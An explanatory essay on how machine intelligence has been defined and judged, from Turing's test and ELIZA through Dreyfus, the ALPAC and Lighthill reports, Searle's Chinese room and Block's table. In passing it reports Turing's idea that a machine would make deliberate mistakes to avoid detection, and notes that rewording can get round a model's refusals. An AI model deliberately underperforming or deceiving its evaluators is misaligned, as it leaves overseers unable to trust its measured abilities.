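# What counts as intelligence in a machine: the shifting standard and the "AI is dumb" argument

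## What intelligence, capability and a moved goalpost mean

Since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a conversation test for machines, people have named tasks that would show a computer to be intelligent, and have often stopped counting them as signs of intelligence once a computer could do them. Researchers call this pattern the artificial intelligence (AI) effect. In public debate, some people similarly argue that AI is "dumb" because the systems make childish mistakes or only predict words, and that nobody need expect or fear much from them. Whether either way of thinking is reasonable depends on what "intelligent" means in each use and on what a test result can show.

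One test from the 2010s is unusually well documented because two of its designers later wrote about its failure. In 2012, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by the computer scientists Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, proposed a substitute for Turing's test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. If a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. The sentences are otherwise identical, so shallow clues such as word order and vocabulary cannot give the right answer to both. People answer at once, but the three argued that a machine would have to know something about objects and containers. Their strongest claim was that anything that answers a series of such questions correctly is very probably "thinking in the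 full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". They preferred to defend a weaker claim, that such a machine would be behaving in a way that shows thinking in people.

In a 2016 contest on Winograd schemas, the best program scored 58%, according to the contest's web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, and the organisers awarded no prize. By November 2019, a system built on a language model had passed 90% on the standard set of 273 questions. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that solving the schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence". Two of them, Davis and Morgenstern, were also among the three people who wrote the 2012 paper on the challenge.

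### Four senses of intelligence

In the plainest sense of the word, a machine is intelligent if it does a task that people need intelligence to do. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined the field in roughly those terms in 1968. By that standard, winning at chess is enough to make a program intelligent at chess.

A stricter standard requires breadth. In 2007 the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed about 70 definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A program that can only play chess does not meet that definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also a standard of breadth, usually meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ.

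Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. His reason was that developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Two systems can therefore get the same score even if one needed ten examples and the other ten million.

On a fourth view, intelligence depends on how a system gets its answers. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reserved the word "intelligence" for doing "more with less", which means using a few compact ideas, adapted by analogy, to solve many problems. Their example is the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, electrostatics and sound. Their counterexample is the pocket calculator, which holds many efficient procedures but cannot turn one into another. Of the four definitions, a calculator therefore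 meets only Minsky's.

None of these senses of intelligence is the same as consciousness. A system is conscious if being that system feels like something. Performance on one task or many is judged by results, and a calculator gets results without anyone supposing that it feels anything. Efficiency of learning is the ratio of skill gained to training data used, and a researcher can measure it without settling whether the learner is aware of anything. The sense concerned with inner process comes closest, since some theories of consciousness also appeal to internal organisation. But feeling may need a different kind of organisation from reasoning by analogy. A newborn can presumably feel pain long before it can reason that way. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives consciousness its own heading, separate from language understanding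 and self-knowledge.

### Capability

People can have much of this dispute without using the word "intelligence". A capability is what a system can reliably do under stated conditions, whatever goes on inside it. Performance is what the system did on a given occasion or test, and competence is the underlying ability, which performance reveals only imperfectly.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin defined capability more exactly in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They imagine Kevin, who is supposed to be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict might be luck, so an examiner has to test him on many vases. A wrong verdict in a dark room does not show that he lacks the skill, so the conditions have to suit him. A perfect record proves little if he has seen these vases before and memorised their labels. For a language model, the wording of the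 request, the presence of worked examples and the procedure for choosing each word of the output are the equivalent of the lighting.

Harding and Sharadin address all three difficulties with a conditional account. A model can do X if, under some set of conditions and across many questions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries" to do X. "Tries" is in quotation marks because they attribute no will to the model. An output counts as an attempt at X when the best explanation of it is that the model was aiming at X. To check this, they propose varying the question. The output should change if the variation matters for X and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 plus 34. If it is adding, its answer will change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded to ask for "the sum of" the two numbers. A model told to answer 57 to everything also gets the original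 question right, but it fails the check because it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24.

An evaluator who follows this account discards the outputs that were not attempts at the task and scores the rest. The more outputs the evaluator discards, the less confidence the score deserves. On this account, a model trained to refuse a harmful request may still have the capability to fulfil it, if a different wording gets round the refusal. High scores can also mislead. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect questions, so its success on them was poor evidence of causal reasoning.

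The check looks only at behaviour, so it cannot distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that "genuine" understanding of meaning and sensitivity to which words occur together may be two such abilities. Evidence of capability can therefore show whether a system does a task, or many tasks, without showing whether it does them by the right kind of process.

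### Training a large language model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. During training, software calculates a penalty from the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next in the text. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The software then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over huge amounts of text. To produce writing, the finished system picks a token according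 to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs again.

Developers then train the network further by reinforcement learning, which rewards whole outputs and adjusts the parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. In one version, people compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Another version produces what developers call reasoning models. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how developers typically show the network curated examples of step-by-step reasoning, then reward it for answers that a computer can check, in formal subjects such as mathematics. The model then writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it tends to do better on hard mathematics and science questions when it is allowed to write more of them. Developers reward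 correct answers at this stage, whether or not any document ever contained the same wording.

### The AI effect and its explanations

The AI effect is the observed tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, described "a chorus of critics" who greeted each success by saying "that's not thinking". The usual example is chess, at which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Moving the goalposts is a narrower charge, that someone replaced a standard after a machine met it, without admitting that the machine had met it. Any given instance of the AI effect has three possible explanations.

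The first is bias. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real" intelligence so that it still sets humans apart. The article also reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 and that this barely made the news. The limited coverage is weak evidence of bias, though, because many specialists had given up on the test before any machine passed it. Levesque and colleagues criticised it in 2012 for rewarding deception, and Chollet called it a red herring in 2019.

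Sometimes the old test was a poor proxy for intelligence. A proxy is a task treated as a sign of intelligence because, in people, the two go together. Chollet makes this argument in reply to McCorduck. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which would also have helped with many other tasks. A program may come to play chess in another way, so its skill doesn't show that it has this ability. On this view, critics who changed their minds about chess were correcting an inference that was valid only for humans.

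It is also possible that nobody changed their mind. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, presents several conflicting verdicts on recent systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that language models are intelligent and also that they can have experiences. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said that current AI is not as smart as a household cat. Nguyen attributes the conflict to people using one word for different facets of intelligence. If one group says that machines have passed a test and another says the test never mattered, an observer who lumps them together as "the critics" will wrongly conclude that the goalpost moved.

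Three questions help to tell these explanations apart, and the Winograd case shows how they work.

Davis and Morgenstern came close to treating the old test as sufficient in 2012, but Hofstadter never did. He wrote to Davis in February 2011, before anyone had seriously attempted the test, predicting that clever engineers would find tricks for this one type of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, said that same spring that a smart graduate student could probably crack it. A graduate student, Vid Kocijan, did build the first program to do much better than chance, and he became first author of the paper on the test's defeat.

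Did the machine pass in the way that made the test informative? The designers, Levesque and colleagues, had argued that beating chance would require working out what was going on in the sentence. The successful systems of 2019 had learned from huge amounts of text and then from similar pronoun puzzles. Kocijan and colleagues point out that skill gained this way may not carry over to other uses of the same knowledge, though they add that this criticism does not apply to later models that succeed without practising on such puzzles. The designers' own position on method was mixed. In 2012 they wrote that if statistical methods worked better than explicit knowledge, "so be it", but a page later they wrote that statistics alone would not be in the spirit of the test. This question is easy to abuse, since any unfamiliar method can be declared the wrong one. A fair judgement depends on whether the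 method generalises, even if it does not resemble a human's.

A new test can be judged by whether it can be stated in advance and whether people can pass it. Kocijan and colleagues suggested having a system read a long document and answer open questions about it, or carry out a new task from verbal instructions. Most adults can do both, although Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are harder to score, which could lead to later disputes. The standard that Krakauer and colleagues set is harder for people to meet. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, objects that it would disqualify most human thinking. He cites a 1980 experiment in which people read about a general who splits his army to converge on a fortress, and then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. Both problems have the same solution, but only 3 of 15 people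 found it. In other versions of the experiment, most people succeeded once they were told that the story was a hint, so the difficulty lies mostly in noticing the analogy unprompted rather than in using it.

Stating a test in advance also matters commercially. Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, an expert panel was to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but someone would still have to decide how to measure "most".

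By these questions, Davis and Morgenstern corrected a proxy in the Winograd case. They acknowledged that machines had met the standard and that their own arguments for it had failed, which someone moving the goalposts avoids admitting. Hofstadter's standard did not change.

### The "AI is dumb" argument

In public, people usually reduce the "AI is dumb" argument to a screenshot of a silly answer or a phrase about autocomplete. The full argument has four steps, and each can be wrong.

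1. *An AI system makes a mistake that a person would not make, or it works by a mechanism that seems too simple for thought.* The example may come from an outdated model or a single unlucky run. The description of the mechanism may be incomplete: "it predicts the next word" fits the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning.

2. *Therefore the system lacks the competence that the task calls for.* A single failed item, in the words of *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), is "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because ambiguous wording or a chance slip can produce it; a stable pattern of failure across similar questions is much better evidence. The inference from mechanism fails differently. Millière and Rathkopf compare a table of memorised sums, which cannot handle a new sum, with a general method of addition that happens to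 differ from the human one. Only the table shows a lack of competence.

3. *Therefore the system is not intelligent.* This depends on the sense. Failure at one task is compatible with success at a great many others, and Nguyen notes that systems able to solve research-level mathematics problems have also asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Researchers call such a profile jagged ability. A slow learner may have great breadth, and a system that lacks the right inner process may still do the task.

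4. *Therefore it cannot take over a given job, poses no serious danger, or needs no new rules.* These conclusions depend on what the system can do, and intelligence in the more demanding senses may be irrelevant to them. Krakauer and colleagues, who doubt that language models are intelligent, expect many of their capabilities to exceed human ones, as calculators have long done in arithmetic.

People also argue in the opposite direction, inferring from one impressive answer that a system is competent, then that it is intelligent, and then that it can be trusted. This argument fails at the same steps, and a memorised answer is as misleading as an unlucky mistake. Some practical conclusions don't depend on whether a system is intelligent. If a driving system makes too many errors, that is reason enough to keep it off the road, however it learned to drive.

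## From Turing's test to the first funding cuts, 1950 to 1973

### The imitation game

Alan Turing wanted to avoid arguing about the meaning of "think". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) remarked that if common usage fixed the word's meaning, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he found absurd. He replaced the question with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the version most people now know, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

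Typed messages hide voice and appearance, so the game separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. The interrogator can ask about anything. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The imagined player takes 30 seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by 100. Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he explained that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away. Levesque and colleagues objected to this deception.

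Turing conceded that the game could be unfair to machines, because a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but so differently from a person that it loses. He argued that this does not matter if a machine wins, so passing still counts in its favour even though failing proves little. He expected that by about 2000 a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. A language model passed a version of the test in 2025. Turing also expected that by 2000 people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", but the dispute between Hinton and LeCun shows that he was wrong about that.

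Much of the paper answers objections. People told Turing that a machine would never be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or do something really new. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and almost without memory. He compared this to English children concluding that everybody speaks English. He also noticed that describing how a machine could do one of these things rarely impressed objectors, who considered any mechanical method "really rather base". This is an early description of the AI effect, written before AI had any successes.

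The objection about novelty goes back to Ada Lovelace. In 1842 she wrote of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he never completed, that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that the evidence available to her did not show what machines in general could do. The Engine was a universal machine, meaning that with enough memory and speed it could imitate any other machine that moves between distinct states. If any such machine can originate something, the Engine could too. This argument is sound, but it leaves open whether any such machine can.

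Turing also answered a related objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, though he admitted that this was largely because he calculated carelessly, and he expected critics to credit the surprise to him rather than to the machine. His better point was that knowing a system's rules does not mean knowing everything that follows from them, so a programmer can write every instruction and still not know what the program will produce.

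### The Logic Theorist and four predictions

Within a few years, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had written the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in formal logic. It compared the expression it had with the one it needed and chose steps that reduced the difference. Researchers call this kind of rule of thumb a heuristic. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) reported that the program proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a founding work of modern logic, while a program by Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, a journal rejected a paper on which Newell and Simon had listed the Logic Theorist as a co-author.

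*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is the published version of a talk Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He said that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

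By the deadline, computers had achieved none of the first three. Deep Blue's chess victory came 30 years late, and Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four, according to the encyclopedia entry *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*. In 1996, a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but proofs of more famous problems came only in the 2020s. The music prediction is harder to judge because Simon never said which critics would have to agree, or how many. The ILLIAC computer was already composing in 1957, and Simon, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), cited "a competent judge" who found the result interesting.

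Psychologists took up computer models slowly, partly because they found the machines exasperating. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reviewed the reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies and found that it still ran no simulations of thought in 1969. In 1965–66 its computer was in use for an average of 83 hours a week, and staff spent 56 of those hours on debugging and maintenance. The idea that the mind is a kind of computer spread in the late 1970s, along with the personal computer.

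The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once that it was irresponsible to apply "think", "learn" and "create" to machines, as the talk had, without carefully defining them. Simon and Newell answered that they used the words exactly as people do to describe human behaviour. That did not settle which sense of intelligence they were claiming. The Logic Theorist did a task for which people need intelligence, but it had none of the breadth Simon promised when he said machines would soon handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

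In an exchange of emails, Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and wrote that he would make them again. He did not explain how they had succeeded, and by their own wording they failed. Critics of AI are often accused of moving the goalposts, but here Simon, a champion of AI, dropped a deadline after machines had missed it. Newell was more self-critical in his later work. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), he turned increasingly to the limitations that kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of mind.

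### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built ELIZA, a program that seemed far more intelligent than it was, and then explained how it worked. He wrote it between 1964 and 1966 and named it after Eliza Doolittle, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Its best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, who can reflect a remark back to the speaker without knowing anything about the subject.

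ELIZA scans a typed sentence for keywords and picks the highest-ranked one. It changes "my" to "your" and "I" to "you". It then uses a rule attached to the keyword to cut the sentence into pieces, and fits some of them into a template for the reply. In a conversation reprinted in Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, a woman types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program discards "Well", finds the keyword "my", swaps the pronouns and prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". When she adds that he says she is depressed, the program applies a rule for "you are" followed by a word such as "sad" or "depressed", and prints "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". If a sentence has no keyword, ELIZA prints a stock phrase such as "please go on", or brings back an earlier remark that contained "my".

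Weizenbaum (1966) wrote in *ELIZA* that once someone explains a program's inner workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to reassess ELIZA in the same way.

They had good reason to. ELIZA immediately fails Harding and Sharadin's check, which is to vary the question. If the woman had typed the nonsense word "glorp" instead of "boyfriend", the program would have printed "YOUR GLORP MADE YOU COME HERE". The explanation counts against ELIZA because it shows where the program will fail. Having simple, comprehensible steps would not be enough to count against it, since any ability that scientists come to understand, including human ones, may turn out to consist of such steps. Weizenbaum's remark describes how observers react,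 and they may react the same way to a program that does not fail.

Users often reacted in the opposite way, crediting the program with understanding because its output read like conversation, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. A Seton Hill University page carries the chatbot developer Richard Wallace's account of a well-known story, in which Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of her conversations with the program. The story shows that she valued her privacy, but she may still have known that ELIZA was a machine. Weizenbaum himself drew no sharp line between human and machine understanding at this time. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he argued that absolute understanding is impossible for either, and that how much understanding is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation.

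### Dreyfus against the digital computer

Writing for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California where Newell had worked, Dreyfus made the first long and detailed case against AI research. He saw early success followed by unexpected difficulty in four fields. A program by Arthur Samuel had beaten a former Connecticut champion at checkers, but chess programs remained poor, and the one by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Programs for solving problems, translating languages and recognising patterns had stalled too. Dreyfus put this down to three things that people can do and digital computers, in his view, cannot.

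Dreyfus called one of these human abilities fringe consciousness. People take account of things they are not attending to, as when someone notices a clock only because it has stopped ticking. A chess player whose spoken thoughts Simon had recorded first noticed an undefended rook and only then counted through possible moves. Dreyfus argued that nothing in the record suggested the player had found the rook through a rapid unconscious search. A second ability is telling what is essential in a problem from what is incidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program planned its proofs using only "essential" operations, but they had sorted the operations themselves before the programming began. Dreyfus concluded that they, not the program, had supplied the insight. People also tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and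 it is precise enough for each.

Dreyfus argued that computers were limited in principle. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but what decides the race may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A computer would never finish checking every fact that might matter, and if it ruled some out in advance, it would sometimes miss the one that did. Dreyfus therefore divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought computers could handle rote association and simple formal systems such as checkers, could make only slight progress in complex formal systems such as chess, and could do nothing with everyday activity such as using a natural language. He compared researchers who expected steady progress from one area to the next to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like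 dirt and so kept trying to turn lead into gold. He recommended that people and computers work together, each doing what they did best.

Seymour Papert of MIT replied in a furious draft, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of relying on the oldest programs and of mistaking the move to specialised technical problems for stagnation. Papert conceded that a computer betting at the racetrack would miss some relevant facts, but said that every human gambler does too, and that Dreyfus had compared the machine with a person who never misses anything. He also objected to the claim that computers cannot resolve ambiguity because each word's meaning depends on the others. By that reasoning, nobody could solve x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, because each unknown depends on the other. He wrote that Dreyfus kept treating his own failure to imagine a method as proof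 that none existed.

These objections seriously weaken the argument from principle, but they don't show that anyone had a method for handling everyday language. Papert admitted that resolving ambiguity was a major practical problem. He also saw that a sceptic could keep objecting forever, saying that a chess program is not intelligent because it was programmed or, if it learned, because it learned under artificial conditions, and so on, "always demanding one more line of proof".

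In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves, according to the game record *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. He had earlier written that one program had lost to a ten-year-old, and that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". When a newsletter printed the game beside that sentence, he protested that he had stated a fact about 1965 and made no prediction. *MacHack Attack* repeats the popular but inaccurate version, in which he had asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old.

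The protest was fair about the sentence itself. But Dreyfus had used the weakness of chess programs as evidence that "the boundary is near", and two years later that evidence no longer held. The result was weak evidence of how far programs would go. Mac Hack had scored half a point from five games in its first tournament, in January 1967, and Greenblatt remarked that Dreyfus was not a particularly good player, according to CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of technology. The game also did not bear on whether a computer could follow a conversation, since Dreyfus had given reasons for putting chess and language in different areas.

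Dreyfus's wider case has held up only in part. In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described two schools of AI, one that wrote down rules for manipulating symbols and one that simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Hubert's 1965 criticisms apply mainly to hand-written rules, where he identified real obstacles. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that neural networks had come to outperform people in three of the four fields that Hubert Dreyfus called stagnant, all but problem solving. Those networks run on digital computers, although Dreyfus had written that progress must await "computers of an entirely different sort".

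### The ALPAC report, 1966

Doubt about AI first affected policy through research budgets, starting with those for machine translation. Dreyfus reported that five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years. In 1964 the research's government sponsors had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories.

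The linguist and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes at length, had already explained why translation was so hard. In his example, a story about little John finding his toy box includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out, because people draw on an unlimited stock of such facts and nobody could list them all for a computer.

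The committee's own case was mainly practical. It found no shortage of human translators. Machine output was hard to read unless a person corrected it, which used up the savings. The committee saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation and recommended funding basic research on language and tools to help human translators. It counted about $20 million in government spending on machine translation and closely related work. American agencies acted on the negative finding much more than on the recommendations, and funding for machine translation largely stopped for more than a decade.

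Supporters of the research answered that the committee had judged early systems by their current output and had considered only the American government's need to read Russian science. Two later systems gave them some support. The US Air Force began using Systran in 1970, and from 1977 a Canadian program, Météo, translated daily weather forecasts, which are repetitive and use a small vocabulary.

The committee was right about the cost and quality of translation in 1966, and its argument did not depend on whether a computer could be intelligent. Bar-Hillel's stronger claim was refuted when machines solved the Winograd schemas, since his sentence requires the same knowledge of relative size as the one about the trophy and the suitcase. But he had also written that only machines able to learn, in a sophisticated sense, would consistently translate well, and the systems that now translate well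 did learn from vast amounts of text.

### The Lighthill report, 1973

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's academic research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI as an outsider. In his 1973 report, he accepted work on practical automation and on computer models of the brain, but attacked the attempt to connect the two by building general-purpose intelligent machines and robots. He found that the results of that attempt fell far short of what researchers had promised.

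Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has b choices at each step, there are bⁿ possible sequences of n steps. Papert took 30 as a plausible figure for the legal moves in a chess position and 7 for checkers. Looking six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, produces 729 million sequences in chess and about 118,000 in checkers. A computer a thousand times as fast could search every chess line only about two moves deeper, because 30 × 30 is already 900. Programs coped by following only promising branches. Lighthill argued that the rules for choosing branches came from people's detailed knowledge of each problem, so a method that worked on a small puzzle would not grow into general intelligence.

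John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, replied that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that Lighthill's scheme left no room for studying problem solving in its own right. He accepted some of the criticism, writing that too much work had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone made a computer do something new and published the fact without learning anything about how intelligence works. Papert had already answered part of Lighthill's case in 1968 by arguing that small experiments on small computers reveal little about what larger efforts could achieve.

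The council cut its support, and substantial AI research survived at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million scheme for computing research that included AI.

Lighthill's arithmetic still holds, and no computer plays chess by examining every line to the end. But he wrongly expected that people would always have to supply the judgement about which branches to follow. Programs later learned it from experience, as Wollowski notes of AlphaGo Zero, which evaluates positions in the board game Go by recognising patterns. Nobody in 1973 had computers powerful enough to do this on such a scale, so Lighthill described the programs of his day fairly. The council, however, was deciding which research to fund, and the performance of existing programs was weak evidence of what further research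 might find.

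## Chess, Go and the argument that method matters, 1980 to 2016

Dreyfus, the ALPAC committee and Lighthill had argued mainly from what computer programs could not do. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that a computer that answered every question as well as a person would still understand nothing. A year later Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* a machine that would pass Turing's test with no intelligence at all. If either is right, correct answers are not enough, and it matters how a machine produces them. The same idea reached a much wider public in 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion and many people replied that the way it had won did not count.

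### Searle's Chinese room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank of Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrived burned and he stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program would answer that he did not eat the hamburger. It could infer this detail, which was not in the story, because it stored a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers believed that such a program literally understands the story, a view that Searle called strong AI. He had no objection to "weak AI", which uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

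He imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. He doesn't know that the batches are a description of restaurants, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. His argument has five steps.

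1. A program is purely formal. It specifies what to do with symbols according to their shape, whatever they mean.
2. Understanding a story involves mental states that are about something, such as hamburgers. Philosophers call this property intentionality.
3. The man in the room carries out the program perfectly and understands no Chinese.
4. The same would be true of any other program, because a person could follow its rules without learning what the symbols mean. Carrying out a program is therefore never enough for understanding.
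5. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the man lacks, so its program does not make it understand either.

Searle accepted that machines can think, since he considered brains to be machines, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. But he objected to treating a simulation as the thing it simulates. A computer model of a rainstorm, for example, does not get anyone wet.

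According to the systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head, outdoors. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle added that, by the same reasoning, a stomach would count as understanding, because it also takes something in, processes it and puts something out.

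The robot reply, from Yale, was to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to real things. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols. He also pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough.

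Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not, which many philosophers would deny. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument's wider target is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether neurons or transistors play it. For a functionalist, the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the memorised rules produce states related to one another as a Chinese speaker's are. It is also hard to find understanding by inspecting the parts of a system. Block reports an example from the philosopher William Lycan, who imagined shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside a living brain. An observer that small would see molecules bouncing about and might find it absurd that they amounted to anybody's experience.

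Even if Searle's Chinese room argument succeeds, it doesn't show a limit on what programs can do, because he stipulates that the room's answers are perfect. He drew the same distinction when he wrote that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality". The thought experiment can't show that a program will never do a translator's job, because it assumes a program that already does it.

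### Block's conversation table

Block was attacking the definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. In his counterexample, a team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and keeps those in which the second party replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence from one of them. Block said the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers had thought of every clever reply in advance.

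The table would be impossibly large. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 words, with ten sensible choices for each. There are 100 ways to choose the first two words, 1,000 ways to choose the first three, and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible conversations. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom could store a whole conversation, there would be too few for conversations longer than 80 words. Block described a smaller version that stores only one reply to each remark, but it still needs about 10⁵⁰⁰ branches if the judge types half of the words. Block himself estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for 100 sentences of 20 words each.

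Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. A definition has to hold in every imaginable case, and someone whose definition of "life" included paper clips could not defend it by saying that the paper clips were hypothetical. This is sound as an objection to the definition. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues, against Block, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows it to be unintelligent.

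No real machine could store a big enough table of replies, so one that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge chooses must work out most of its replies by some more compact method. That method may still be shallow. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted to save the definition by adding that the machine must avoid an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that this conceded his point, because it made intelligence depend partly on what goes on inside the machine. He was right, but Dennett's condition also explains why good performance in an open-ended test is evidence about how the machine works.

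Stored answers are a problem when a test is short or its questions are known in advance. GPT-4's memorised questions about cause and effect are a recent example. Block suggested that a modest stock of conversations, combined with tricks like ELIZA's, might do as well as the bored and distracted people who would actually take part in a Turing test. He also told a story about Jones, who seems to be a chess genius but is using a trick from a comic book. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each one's moves to the other board.

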